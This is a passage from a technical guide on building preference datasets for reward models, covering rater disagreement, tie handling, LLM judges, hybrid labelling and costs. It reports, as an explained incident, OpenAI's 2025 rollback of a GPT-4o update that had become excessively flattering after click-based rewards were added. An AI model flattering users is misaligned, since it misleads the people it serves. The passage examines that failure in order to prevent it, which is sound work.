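| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. The researchers attribute the increases for sycophancy and structure to overcorrection, since the reward models had rewarded those features no more than people did. The method risks overcorrection because it always puts the feature in the losing response and doesn't measure how much users dislike it. It would be safer to have users judge the counterfactual pairs and train on their choices, including cases where the longer response wins.

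The human votes are also a less reliable standard than the paper's agreement rates suggest. Those rates run from 71.9% for length to 85.7% for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves. But a 2-to-1 vote counts as two-thirds agreement, so three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75%. Length and sycophancy (74.1%) are both below that, although some votes for a tie may have lowered them. A model can't agree closely with a majority that is itself close to random, so part of the 39.4% is noise in the human votes.

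### Disagreement that isn't error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets that have several annotators for each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

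The researchers examined a sample of the disagreements by hand and attributed most of them to taste or unclear prompts. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while factual errors or broken output played a part in only 14% and 24%. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either.

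Developers often keep only the majority's choice, which has a similar but milder effect to NVIDIA's filtering. With three raters per pair, the recorded share for A rises from 69% to 77%, and the fitted weights rise from 6 and 0.5 to about 9.5 and 0.76, while the trade-off rate hardly changes (12.4). Fitting the model to the individual choices fixes this too.

A reward model that reads the text has to identify which pairs divide people, so keeping every annotator's choice isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues tested how well models do this, using a score on which guessing gives 0.5. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response reached 0.58 to 0.65, and the best of them predicted preferences as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models. Those scores are still too low to rely on for any single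 pair.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness with a different method in *Beyond the Binary*. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. An older reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, and at 0.57 when it had several. The average error in the predicted share rose from 16 to 26 percentage points.

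They had also expected the model to do badly when the two responses were paraphrases of each other, but the correlation was almost the same as for other pairs (0.63 and 0.64). As a remedy, they had Llama 3 70B vote ten times on each training pair and required a larger gap between the scores when the votes agreed. This raised the correlation on prompts with several correct answers from 0.57 to 0.63. The gain is small and was measured on 106 pairs, and simulated votes may not match how real users would split.

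If the disagreement follows a known division, such as doctors versus pupils, the developer can fit separate weights for each group. Otherwise the fitted scores are roughly Borda counts, and the developer has to decide whether that average is acceptable.

### Near-ties and forced choices

How you treat answers from raters who can't decide affects the preference model's fit. Suppose 54% of raters prefer A, 16% prefer B and 30% can't choose.

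| What happens to the undecided 30% | Recorded share for A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| They have to choose, and pick at random | 69% | 0.80 |
| They call a tie, and the developer drops the ties | 77% | 1.22 |
| They have to choose, and pick the clearer response | 54% | 0.16 |

When people have to choose between two responses that seem equally good to them, they often fall back on a habit, such as taking the longer response or the one on the left. Randomizing the order of the responses cancels out a habit based on position, but not one based on length or clarity. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for AI-generated video, lists this subjective tie-breaking as a known source of noise in pairwise data.

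The developer can detect such a habit by allowing ties on half of a small batch. If graders who must choose favour the clearer response more often than graders who can call a tie (counting each tie as half a win), undecided graders are inflating the clarity weight. Allowing ties and keeping them in the fit corrects this. Graded labels also help. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a model trained on them made less confident predictions when the preference was subtle or ambiguous.

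### Raters who are not the users

Careful, unbiased raters can still have different preferences from the users. In the example with doctors and pupils, 60% of users are doctors and prefer A. If only 40% of the raters are doctors, B wins by 60% to 40%. The developer can correct this by weighting each doctor's choice by 1.5 and each pupil's by two-thirds, but only if they know which differences between people matter.

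Agreement among raters can't show whether they share end users' preferences. InstructGPT's second group of labellers agreed with each other more often than the first group did, but both groups came from the same vendors. Lambert lists as an open question whether labels from paid workers carry over to end users.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. One response in each pair drew on a profile of the user and the other didn't. With ordinary instructions for using the profile, people preferred the personalised response in 38.7% of comparisons and the other in 41.9%. An LLM judge and several reward models, which were also given the relevant parts of the profile, chose the personalised response much more often than the users did. On 291 comparisons with a clear preference, the LLM judge agreed with the user 59.6%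 of the time and the reward models averaged 58.8%.

A logistic regression on 12 features of the responses, fitted to other participants' choices, reached 72.8%. So a few hundred choices by real users improved the predictions more than a detailed profile did. The outsiders in this study were models. Human raters might have done better, though they wouldn't normally have the profile.

People recruited to resemble a product's users can still disagree a great deal. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recruited such people for one product feature and asked them about 50 cases on which two classifiers disagreed. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, though the cases were chosen to be hard.

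### Raters who copy a chatbot's answer

A rater can also paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its verdict. There is little public evidence on how often this happens in preference work. Suppose users choose a flattering response 50% of the time, while a chatbot chooses it 80% of the time, which is within the range Bharadwaj and colleagues measured for LLM judges. If raters copy 30% of their choices, the recorded share of flattering choices is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%. The fitted model then rewards flattery that users don't want. The developer has also paid human wages for the copied labels, which it could have got from a language model for much less.

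Ordinary quality checks can make this worse. Raters who copy the same chatbot will agree with each other and get most known-answer questions right, so they may look like the project's best raters. Requiring detailed written reasons may even encourage copying, because a chatbot can write them quickly.

Better signs that a rater is using an LLM are answers that arrive faster than anyone could read the responses, and agreement with one LLM judge far more often than other raters show. The developer can also include counterfactual pairs on which users and LLM judges are known to differ. Paying raters for their time instead of for each finished task removes much of the temptation to use an LLM.

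### Comparisons that age

A preference dataset goes out of date when the model it came from improves. The new model's responses tend to be closer in quality, so each comparison is harder to judge and contains less information. If the typical gap in factuality scores between two responses shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, the developer needs about five times as many comparisons to estimate the factuality weight equally well.

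In Stiennon and colleagues' data, researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of comparisons between a basic model's summary and one written by a person, but on only about 65% when both summaries came from the same fully trained model. Agreement can therefore fall because the model has improved and the judgements have become harder, even if the raters are as careful as before.

Raters' standards may also drift. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, labellers originally rated texts from 1 to 10, and their scores shifted as they got used to the changing model's output. Comparisons avoid some of this drift, since both responses come from the same period. To check for any remaining drift, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a basic model's summary and a human-written one in most batches, and found that labellers preferred the human one at a roughly constant rate over time.

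There are no good recent measurements of how fast preference data loses its value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting data in rounds as the model changes, and Lambert notes that Meta did this in 14 stages for Llama 2. A project with 800 comparisons is too small for 14 stages, but it can reserve a quarter of its budget for comparing the next version's responses.

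### A quality plan

Most of these checks are cheap if the developer plans them before collecting the data. Here is a plan for 800 pairs and 200 raters:

| Check | Extra choices | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Three people judge a random tenth of the pairs | 160 | Disagreement between people |
| Each person judges one pair with a known answer | 200 | Slips |
| 40 people repeat one choice a few days later | 40 | Slips and weak preferences |

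At $5.10 a choice, the total is about $6,100, compared with $4,100 for the 800 choices alone. If raters get 20 of the 200 known-answer pairs wrong, the slip rate is 10%, give or take 4 percentage points. In some of these pairs, the right choice should depend on a factual error, because raters may slip more often on such pairs.

Four choices per person are too few to estimate each rater's error rate. On a larger project, the developer can replace e in the earlier formula with a separate rate for each rater, but this takes many known-answer pairs. A rater who gets 2 out of 20 wrong could have a true error rate anywhere from 1% to 32%, while one who gets 10 out of 100 wrong could have a rate between 5% and 18%. The rates should not be based on agreement with other raters, because a pupil on a panel of doctors would look careless just for having different preferences.

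Even unreliable raters provide some information. On a close pair, a choice by a rater with a slip rate of e contains about (1 − 2e)² as much information as an error-free choice, which is 64% at a slip rate of 10%, 36% at 20% and 4% at 40%. So it makes sense to drop only the worst raters and give other unreliable ones less weight. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing labellers with low agreement didn't help their reward model, and that removing low-confidence choices made it worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports better results from relabelling comparisons that had been filtered out and putting them back, though the reason this worked isn't fully understood.

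Adjudication, in which people discuss a disagreement and settle it, helps with questions of fact and unclear instructions. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed on about 95% of comparisons after discussing them. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI often had a second labeller comment on the first one's work and let the first reply. But adjudication is unsuitable for matters of taste, because if a doctor and a pupil discuss A and B until they agree, the developer no longer knows what either would have chosen.

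The remaining decision is whether to pay for a second label on an old pair or for a label on a new pair. Extra labels on the same pair improve accuracy less than one might expect, because labellers tend to make mistakes on the same hard pairs. In the summary data, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labellers' errors had been independent, it would have reached 81%.

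For fitting weights, a second label is worth roughly this fraction of a new pair:

v / (v + 2τ²), where v = 1 / (p(1 − p))

Here τ is the typical distance, in log-odds, between a pair's true split and the regression's prediction. The pairs with three labels help to estimate it. It is above zero because users also react to things that no grader scores. For a pair with a 69:31 split, v is 4.7. If τ is 1, a second label is worth 70% as much as a new pair, so buying one is better only if preparing a new pair costs more than about 43% of the price of a label, or $2.20 here. Generating two responses and scoring them with LLM judges usually costs much less than that, so one label per pair is best. But if a doctor first spends $37.50 worth of time (15 minutes) marking the errors in each pair, the developer should have about six people judge it.

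## Cheaper sources of preference labels

With one human rater per pair, 50,000 comparisons cost about $255,000. A language model can label the same pairs for around a thousand dollars, and signals such as thumbs-up clicks cost almost nothing. Both kinds of label have biases that more data won't remove, so a developer who uses them still needs some comparisons made by human raters.

### AI feedback and its price

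Anthropic first trained a language model on AI feedback in 2022, as part of a method called Constitutional AI. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared a version of this method with human feedback. They gave Google's PaLM 2 a description of the task and two responses, had it reason about their quality, and then asked which was better. They used the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" rather than its one-word answer. Language models often favour one position, so they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model to reproduce the averaged probabilities, which might be 0.6 and 0.4.

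They estimated that a machine label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, about 11 times as much. The gap has since widened. In Sunkavalli's 2026 essay audit, an LLM judge cost about 0.4 cents per request. Labelling a pair takes two requests, each containing two responses, so a reasonable estimate is one or two cents per pair. With the pay and overhead assumed earlier, one human rater's choice costs about $5.10, or 250 to 500 times as much.

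In Lee and colleagues' experiments, cheap AI labels trained models about as well as human labels did. Both summarization models started from a model that had already learned from example summaries. People preferred the summaries of the model trained on AI labels to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. In direct comparisons between the two kinds of trained model, people split 50:50 on summaries and 52:48 on helpful dialogue. Training on AI labels did better on harmlessness, producing 88% harmless responses compared with 76%. Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no improvement over human labels alone.

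Cheap labels are no help where the labelling model can't do the task. In *HRLAIF* (2024), using GPT-3.5 Turbo to label nine responses to a prompt cost ¥0.32, while having three people label a single pair cost ¥6.3. But the machine labels were only 55.55% accurate on maths. A multi-stage procedure raised their accuracy to 80.0% and their price to ¥0.35, so developers should try a better procedure before giving up on machine labels.

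### Where machine labels differ from people's

PaLM 2's labels matched human choices in 78.0% of summary comparisons, 69.1% of helpfulness comparisons and 72.1% of harmlessness comparisons. The summary figure overstates agreement because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human labeller was confident. Agreement also depended on the size of the labelling model, and the smallest PaLM 2 matched human choices in only 62.7% of summary comparisons.

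Newer models don't necessarily match human preferences more often. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to label 155,577 pairs that Arena's users had voted on. The model's labels matched the votes 68.1% of the time. Much of the disagreement may come from inconsistency among the voters. In the study of people's own ChatGPT queries, participants repeated only 68% of their choices three days later.

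Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is less noisy but more biased. Human data has little bias only by comparison, since crowdworkers also overrate confident answers. An agreement rate can't distinguish noise from bias, but bias does more damage because it changes what the reward model rewards.

Training the judge on comparisons can make it agree with the labels more often. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the untrained judge picked the labelled winner 67.75% of the time when prompted to reason first, and 52.25% when not. Models trained on UltraFeedback comparisons, including an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, reached 73 to 74%.

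They also trained a judge to reason. The judge wrote several explanations and verdicts for each pair, and training made the explanations that led to the labelled winner more likely than those that didn't. The advantage of this approach appeared when they trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic problems, and then tested on different reasoning questions from RewardBench:

| Method | Held-out UltraInteract pairs | RewardBench reasoning questions |
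|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Bradley-Terry model | about 94% | below 50% |
| Judge trained to reason | 90.2% | 87.2% |

A Bradley-Terry model is therefore a good choice for responses like those it was trained on, but a prompted judge can be much safer for other responses. The UltraFeedback result is weaker evidence about what users prefer, because a language model labeled that dataset and the trained models learned to match its preferences.

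### Contradictory verdicts

LLM judges can have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had several models compare every pair among four responses to the same prompt. On average, 4.9% of the sets of four contained a cycle, and the worst model produced cycles in 6.7%. Picking every winner at random would produce cycles in 62.5%, so these judges were mostly consistent.

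Among four prompts for the same judge, the more accurate ones also produced more cycles. The most accurate prompt picked the right response 85.7% of the time and produced cycles in 6.7% of sets, while the least accurate was right 76.8% of the time and produced cycles in 2.3% of sets. Ties could explain part of this, because a tie counted as a wrong answer but couldn't form part of a cycle. A low cycle rate is a poor reason to choose a judge, since even one that always picked the longer response would hardly ever produce a cycle.

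Liu and colleagues repair the verdicts by removing the fewest needed to break every cycle, then score each response by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. A model trained on these scores reached 52.7 on the benchmark Arena-Hard, versus 51.4 for one trained on plain win rates. Each figure is the best score from any point in two training runs, so the 1.3-point gap could be due to chance. Removing cycles also requires extra comparisons, because the judge has to compare every pair in the group.

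### When an LLM judge sets the weights

Bias in the labels is a bigger problem for a common scale than cycles are. Suppose a developer has LLM judges score factuality and clarity, and has another language model choose between the responses. The regression will recover that model's trade-off rate. If the model treats the whole factuality scale as worth 5 points of clarity, the fitted rate will be close to 5, even if users' rate is 12.

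Using a language model's labels also changes the unit, because its choices are usually more consistent than a crowd's. All the scores are still on one scale, but that scale is based on the labelling model's choices. For example, the fitted weights might be 12 and 2.4, where users' choices would give 6 and 0.5. The log-odds of preferring A to B are then 12 × 0.3 − 2.4 × 2 = −1.2, which means a 23% chance of choosing A, although 69% of users prefer A.

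The preference model would still pass the usual checks, as it would with raters who share a bias, because the held-out choices come from the same source as the training choices. If one language model supplies both the scores and the choices, a halo effect could make the fit look even better.

A developer can correct the bias with a random sample of pairs that both people and the machine have labelled. To estimate how often users prefer the more factual response, for example, the developer can calculate

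estimate = human average + c × (machine average on all pairs − machine average on the sample)

The human average keeps the estimate centred on what people want, and the term in brackets removes some of the chance variation in the sample. If both kinds of label split evenly and match each other with probability a, the best c is 2a − 1. With almost unlimited machine labels, the share of human labels this saves is

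(2a − 1)²

Machine labels reduce the number of human choices needed by only 13% when they match people's choices 68% of the time, and by 31% when they match 78% of the time. A developer who would otherwise need 800 human choices would still need about 700 in the first case and 550 in the second. Machine labels are therefore a poor substitute for people for measuring people's trade-off rate. They are much more useful for giving a reward model many examples of factual errors and unclear writing.

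### Sending the hard cases to people

A developer can use a language model to label the easy pairs and pay people to label the rest. Miranda and colleagues (2024) proposed hybrid routing, in which a model predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on different mixtures of human and machine labels. They found that human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

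Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for labelling errors instead:

1. A language model labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels and sorts the pairs by how strongly its scores support each label.
3. The developer keeps the strongly supported labels, reverses those that the reward model strongly contradicts, and asks people about pairs near the bottom of the list that remain unclear.
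4. The developer trains the reward model again, repeating each human label several times and leaving out doubtful machine labels. Then the cycle starts over.

They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF and on summary comparisons, with GPT-4o as the first labeller. To reduce the labelling work further, they ran the cycle on a quarter of each dataset and used the resulting reward model to label the rest.

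| Dataset | Human labels, as a share of the dataset | Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels | Accuracy after targeted human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6% | 74.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | 7% | 78.8% | 88.0% |

Having people label 6% of 50,000 comparisons means 3,000 human choices, which cost $15,300 at $5.10 each. Without any human labels, five rounds of the same procedure raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

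These savings may not carry over to ordinary data. The 88.0% accuracy on summaries is above the 83% ceiling implied when labellers agree 72% of the time, as OpenAI's did, so the test labels were probably cleaner than single choices by ordinary labellers.

The method can also miss a bias that the language model shows consistently. If GPT-4o always chose the flattering response, the reward model would learn to reward flattery and would strongly support those labels, so people would check almost none of them. Xu and colleagues have people check some strongly supported labels, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset, which would be fewer than 50 pairs in a dataset of 50,000. A developer should spend part of the human labelling budget on pairs drawn at random, including those with strongly supported labels.

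### Choosing comparisons actively

The same idea, called active learning, works without machine labels. The developer fits a preference model to a first batch of choices, uses it to pick the next pairs, and repeats. In a Bradley-Terry model, the information that one choice provides about a grader's weight is

(difference in that grader's scores)² × p(1 − p)

so large score differences help, as long as the outcome is still in doubt.

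Suppose the graders disagree on 20% of randomly chosen pairs, in the same way as on A and B, and one response leads on both qualities in the other 80%. If the preference model has a separate weight for each grader, only the 20% help to predict the choice between A and B. A developer who selected 160 such pairs directly would therefore predict that choice as precisely as one who used 800 random pairs. This fivefold saving applies only to that one prediction, and estimating the whole trade-off rate still requires pairs with other score differences.

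A reward model that takes text as input may predict close to 50% because users are evenly split, in which case hundreds more labels will only confirm the split. It may also do so because it had too little training data on the topic, in which case a few labels could improve it a lot. To separate these cases, the developer can train several models on different samples of the data and choose pairs for labeling on which their predictions differ. Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017, but found that it made training worse on some tasks. Selecting a whole batch at once can also yield hundreds of nearly identical pairs, so each batch should cover different topics.

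Reported savings from choosing which pairs to label are hard to interpret because the methods usually make other changes too. Xu and colleagues report that each targeted human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a random one on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on summaries. But their full method also repeats human labels and leaves out doubtful machine labels. Without those two steps, thousands of wrong labels stayed in the training data, and five rounds of targeted labelling raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

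### Weighting a large, noisy dataset

Driss and colleagues have a more general way to handle wrong or irrelevant labels. They give every training comparison its own weight:

total loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + …

All the weights start at 1. The researchers train a small reward model, measure its loss on a trusted set of comparisons, and calculate how that loss would change if each weight were slightly higher. They then lower the weights of comparisons that would increase the loss, raise the others and continue training. A weight can fall to zero, which removes the comparison.

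In one experiment, they trained on the 155,577 Arena votes and used 6,796 comparisons from science, maths and coding as the trusted set, with labels from qualified annotators or checks of mathematical correctness. On another 6,796 comparisons of the same kind, the loss was 0.6631 without weighting and 0.5572 with it. Guessing would give 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned almost nothing useful for this domain. Weighting raised the typical probability given to the chosen response from about 52% to 57%, which is still modest.

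They also tested whether Gemini's labels could replace some of the human ones. Adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human labels made the results worse when all labels had equal weight, but better when the weights were learned. Lee and colleagues had found no benefit from mixing the two kinds, perhaps partly because they treated good and bad labels equally. But the test set for this experiment had only 547 comparisons, and on some larger training sets the weights began to overfit the trusted set.

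The trusted set can be small. When the researchers had a fixed number of science, maths and coding comparisons, they got the best results by using 250 to set the weights and training on the rest. Calculating the weights for 77,000 comparisons took about 58 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly $175 at $3 an hour. A rule learned with a small reward model also improved larger ones, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the calculation for them.

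The weights depend on the preferences in the trusted set. If specialists supplied them, the reward model moves towards the specialists' trade-off rate, and if an LLM judge supplied them, the circularity returns. A developer who wants the users' trade-off rate needs a trusted set made up of the users' own choices.

### Signals from use

A product with many users generates feedback at almost no cost. Users click thumbs up or thumbs down, edit responses, or ask for new ones. None of these signals is quite a comparison, and the users who send them aren't a random sample.

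Suppose 10,000 people see a response and 60% of them like it. If 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs up and 4% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs down, the developer sees 60 positive and 160 negative clicks, so only 27% are positive. This distortion would cancel when the developer compared responses in log-odds if people clicked at the same rates for every response. But a more flattering version of the response might make satisfied users twice as likely to click, which would raise its share of positive clicks to 43% even if no more people liked it.

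Edits and repeated requests are closer to comparisons, because both versions answer the same prompt. But people edit responses that are worth fixing and abandon the others, and the edited version always counts as the winner. A user who asks for a second answer was probably unhappy with the first, so pairs collected this way overrepresent bad first answers. A safer method is to show two responses to a small random share of users and ask which they prefer. Some will ignore the question, but the developer controls which pairs they see.

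In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it was excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a reward based on users' clicks can make the total score favour flattery even if the main reward model is unchanged. Suppose the main model scores a flattering response 0.5 lower than a plain one, and the new reward scores it 0.7 higher. The total then favours flattery by 0.2. Because adding a grader changes how the total trades one quality against another, the developer should fit the new signal's weight to users' considered choices, as with any other grader. Clicks are also useful outside training. For example, a cluster of thumbs-down clicks on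 one topic can show where to collect the next comparisons.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer wants to train a reward model on 50,000 pairs of summaries, and two LLM judges already score factuality and clarity reasonably well. People can set the trade-off rate, and the judges can supply the volume:

1. Users choose between the responses in 800 pairs, and the developer fits the regression to their choices.
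2. The judges score all 50,000 pairs. The fitted weights turn each pair of scores into a probability, such as 69% for A over B, and the reward model learns from these probabilities.
3. People label another 3,000 pairs. The developer picks 2,000 of these because the reward model and the regression disagree about them, and draws 1,000 at random to look for biases that the two share.
4. People label a final 500 random pairs, which the developer uses only for testing.

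The judges never choose an overall winner, so their own trade-off rate doesn't affect the labels. The 3,000 human choices also teach the reward model about qualities that neither judge scores. The developer can use 250 of the random ones to set the data weights.

| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that set the trade-off rate, with quality checks | 1,200 | $5.10 | $6,100 |
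| Judge scores | 200,000 | $0.005 | $1,000 |
| Extra human labels | 3,000 | $5.10 | $15,300 |
| Test labels | 500 | $5.10 | $2,550 |
| Computing | 100 hours | $3 | $300 |
| Engineer's time | 160 hours | $100 | $16,000 |
| Total | | | $41,250 |

Having people label all 50,000 pairs once, plus two weeks of an engineer's time, would cost about $263,000. The cheaper plan takes four weeks of the engineer's time but costs about 16% as much overall.

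The saving depends on three assumptions: ordinary users can make the choices, the judges' scores are accurate enough to learn from, and one trade-off rate fits most topics. The 1,000 random pairs test the last two by measuring the average share of users who prefer the predicted winner, to within about 3 percentage points. The developer can also check the larger topics separately. If the summaries are so technical that only doctors can judge the 3,000 extra pairs, those labels alone would cost $172,000, at about $57 a choice. It would then be cheaper to have doctors mark the errors in fewer pairs and let ordinary readers choose.
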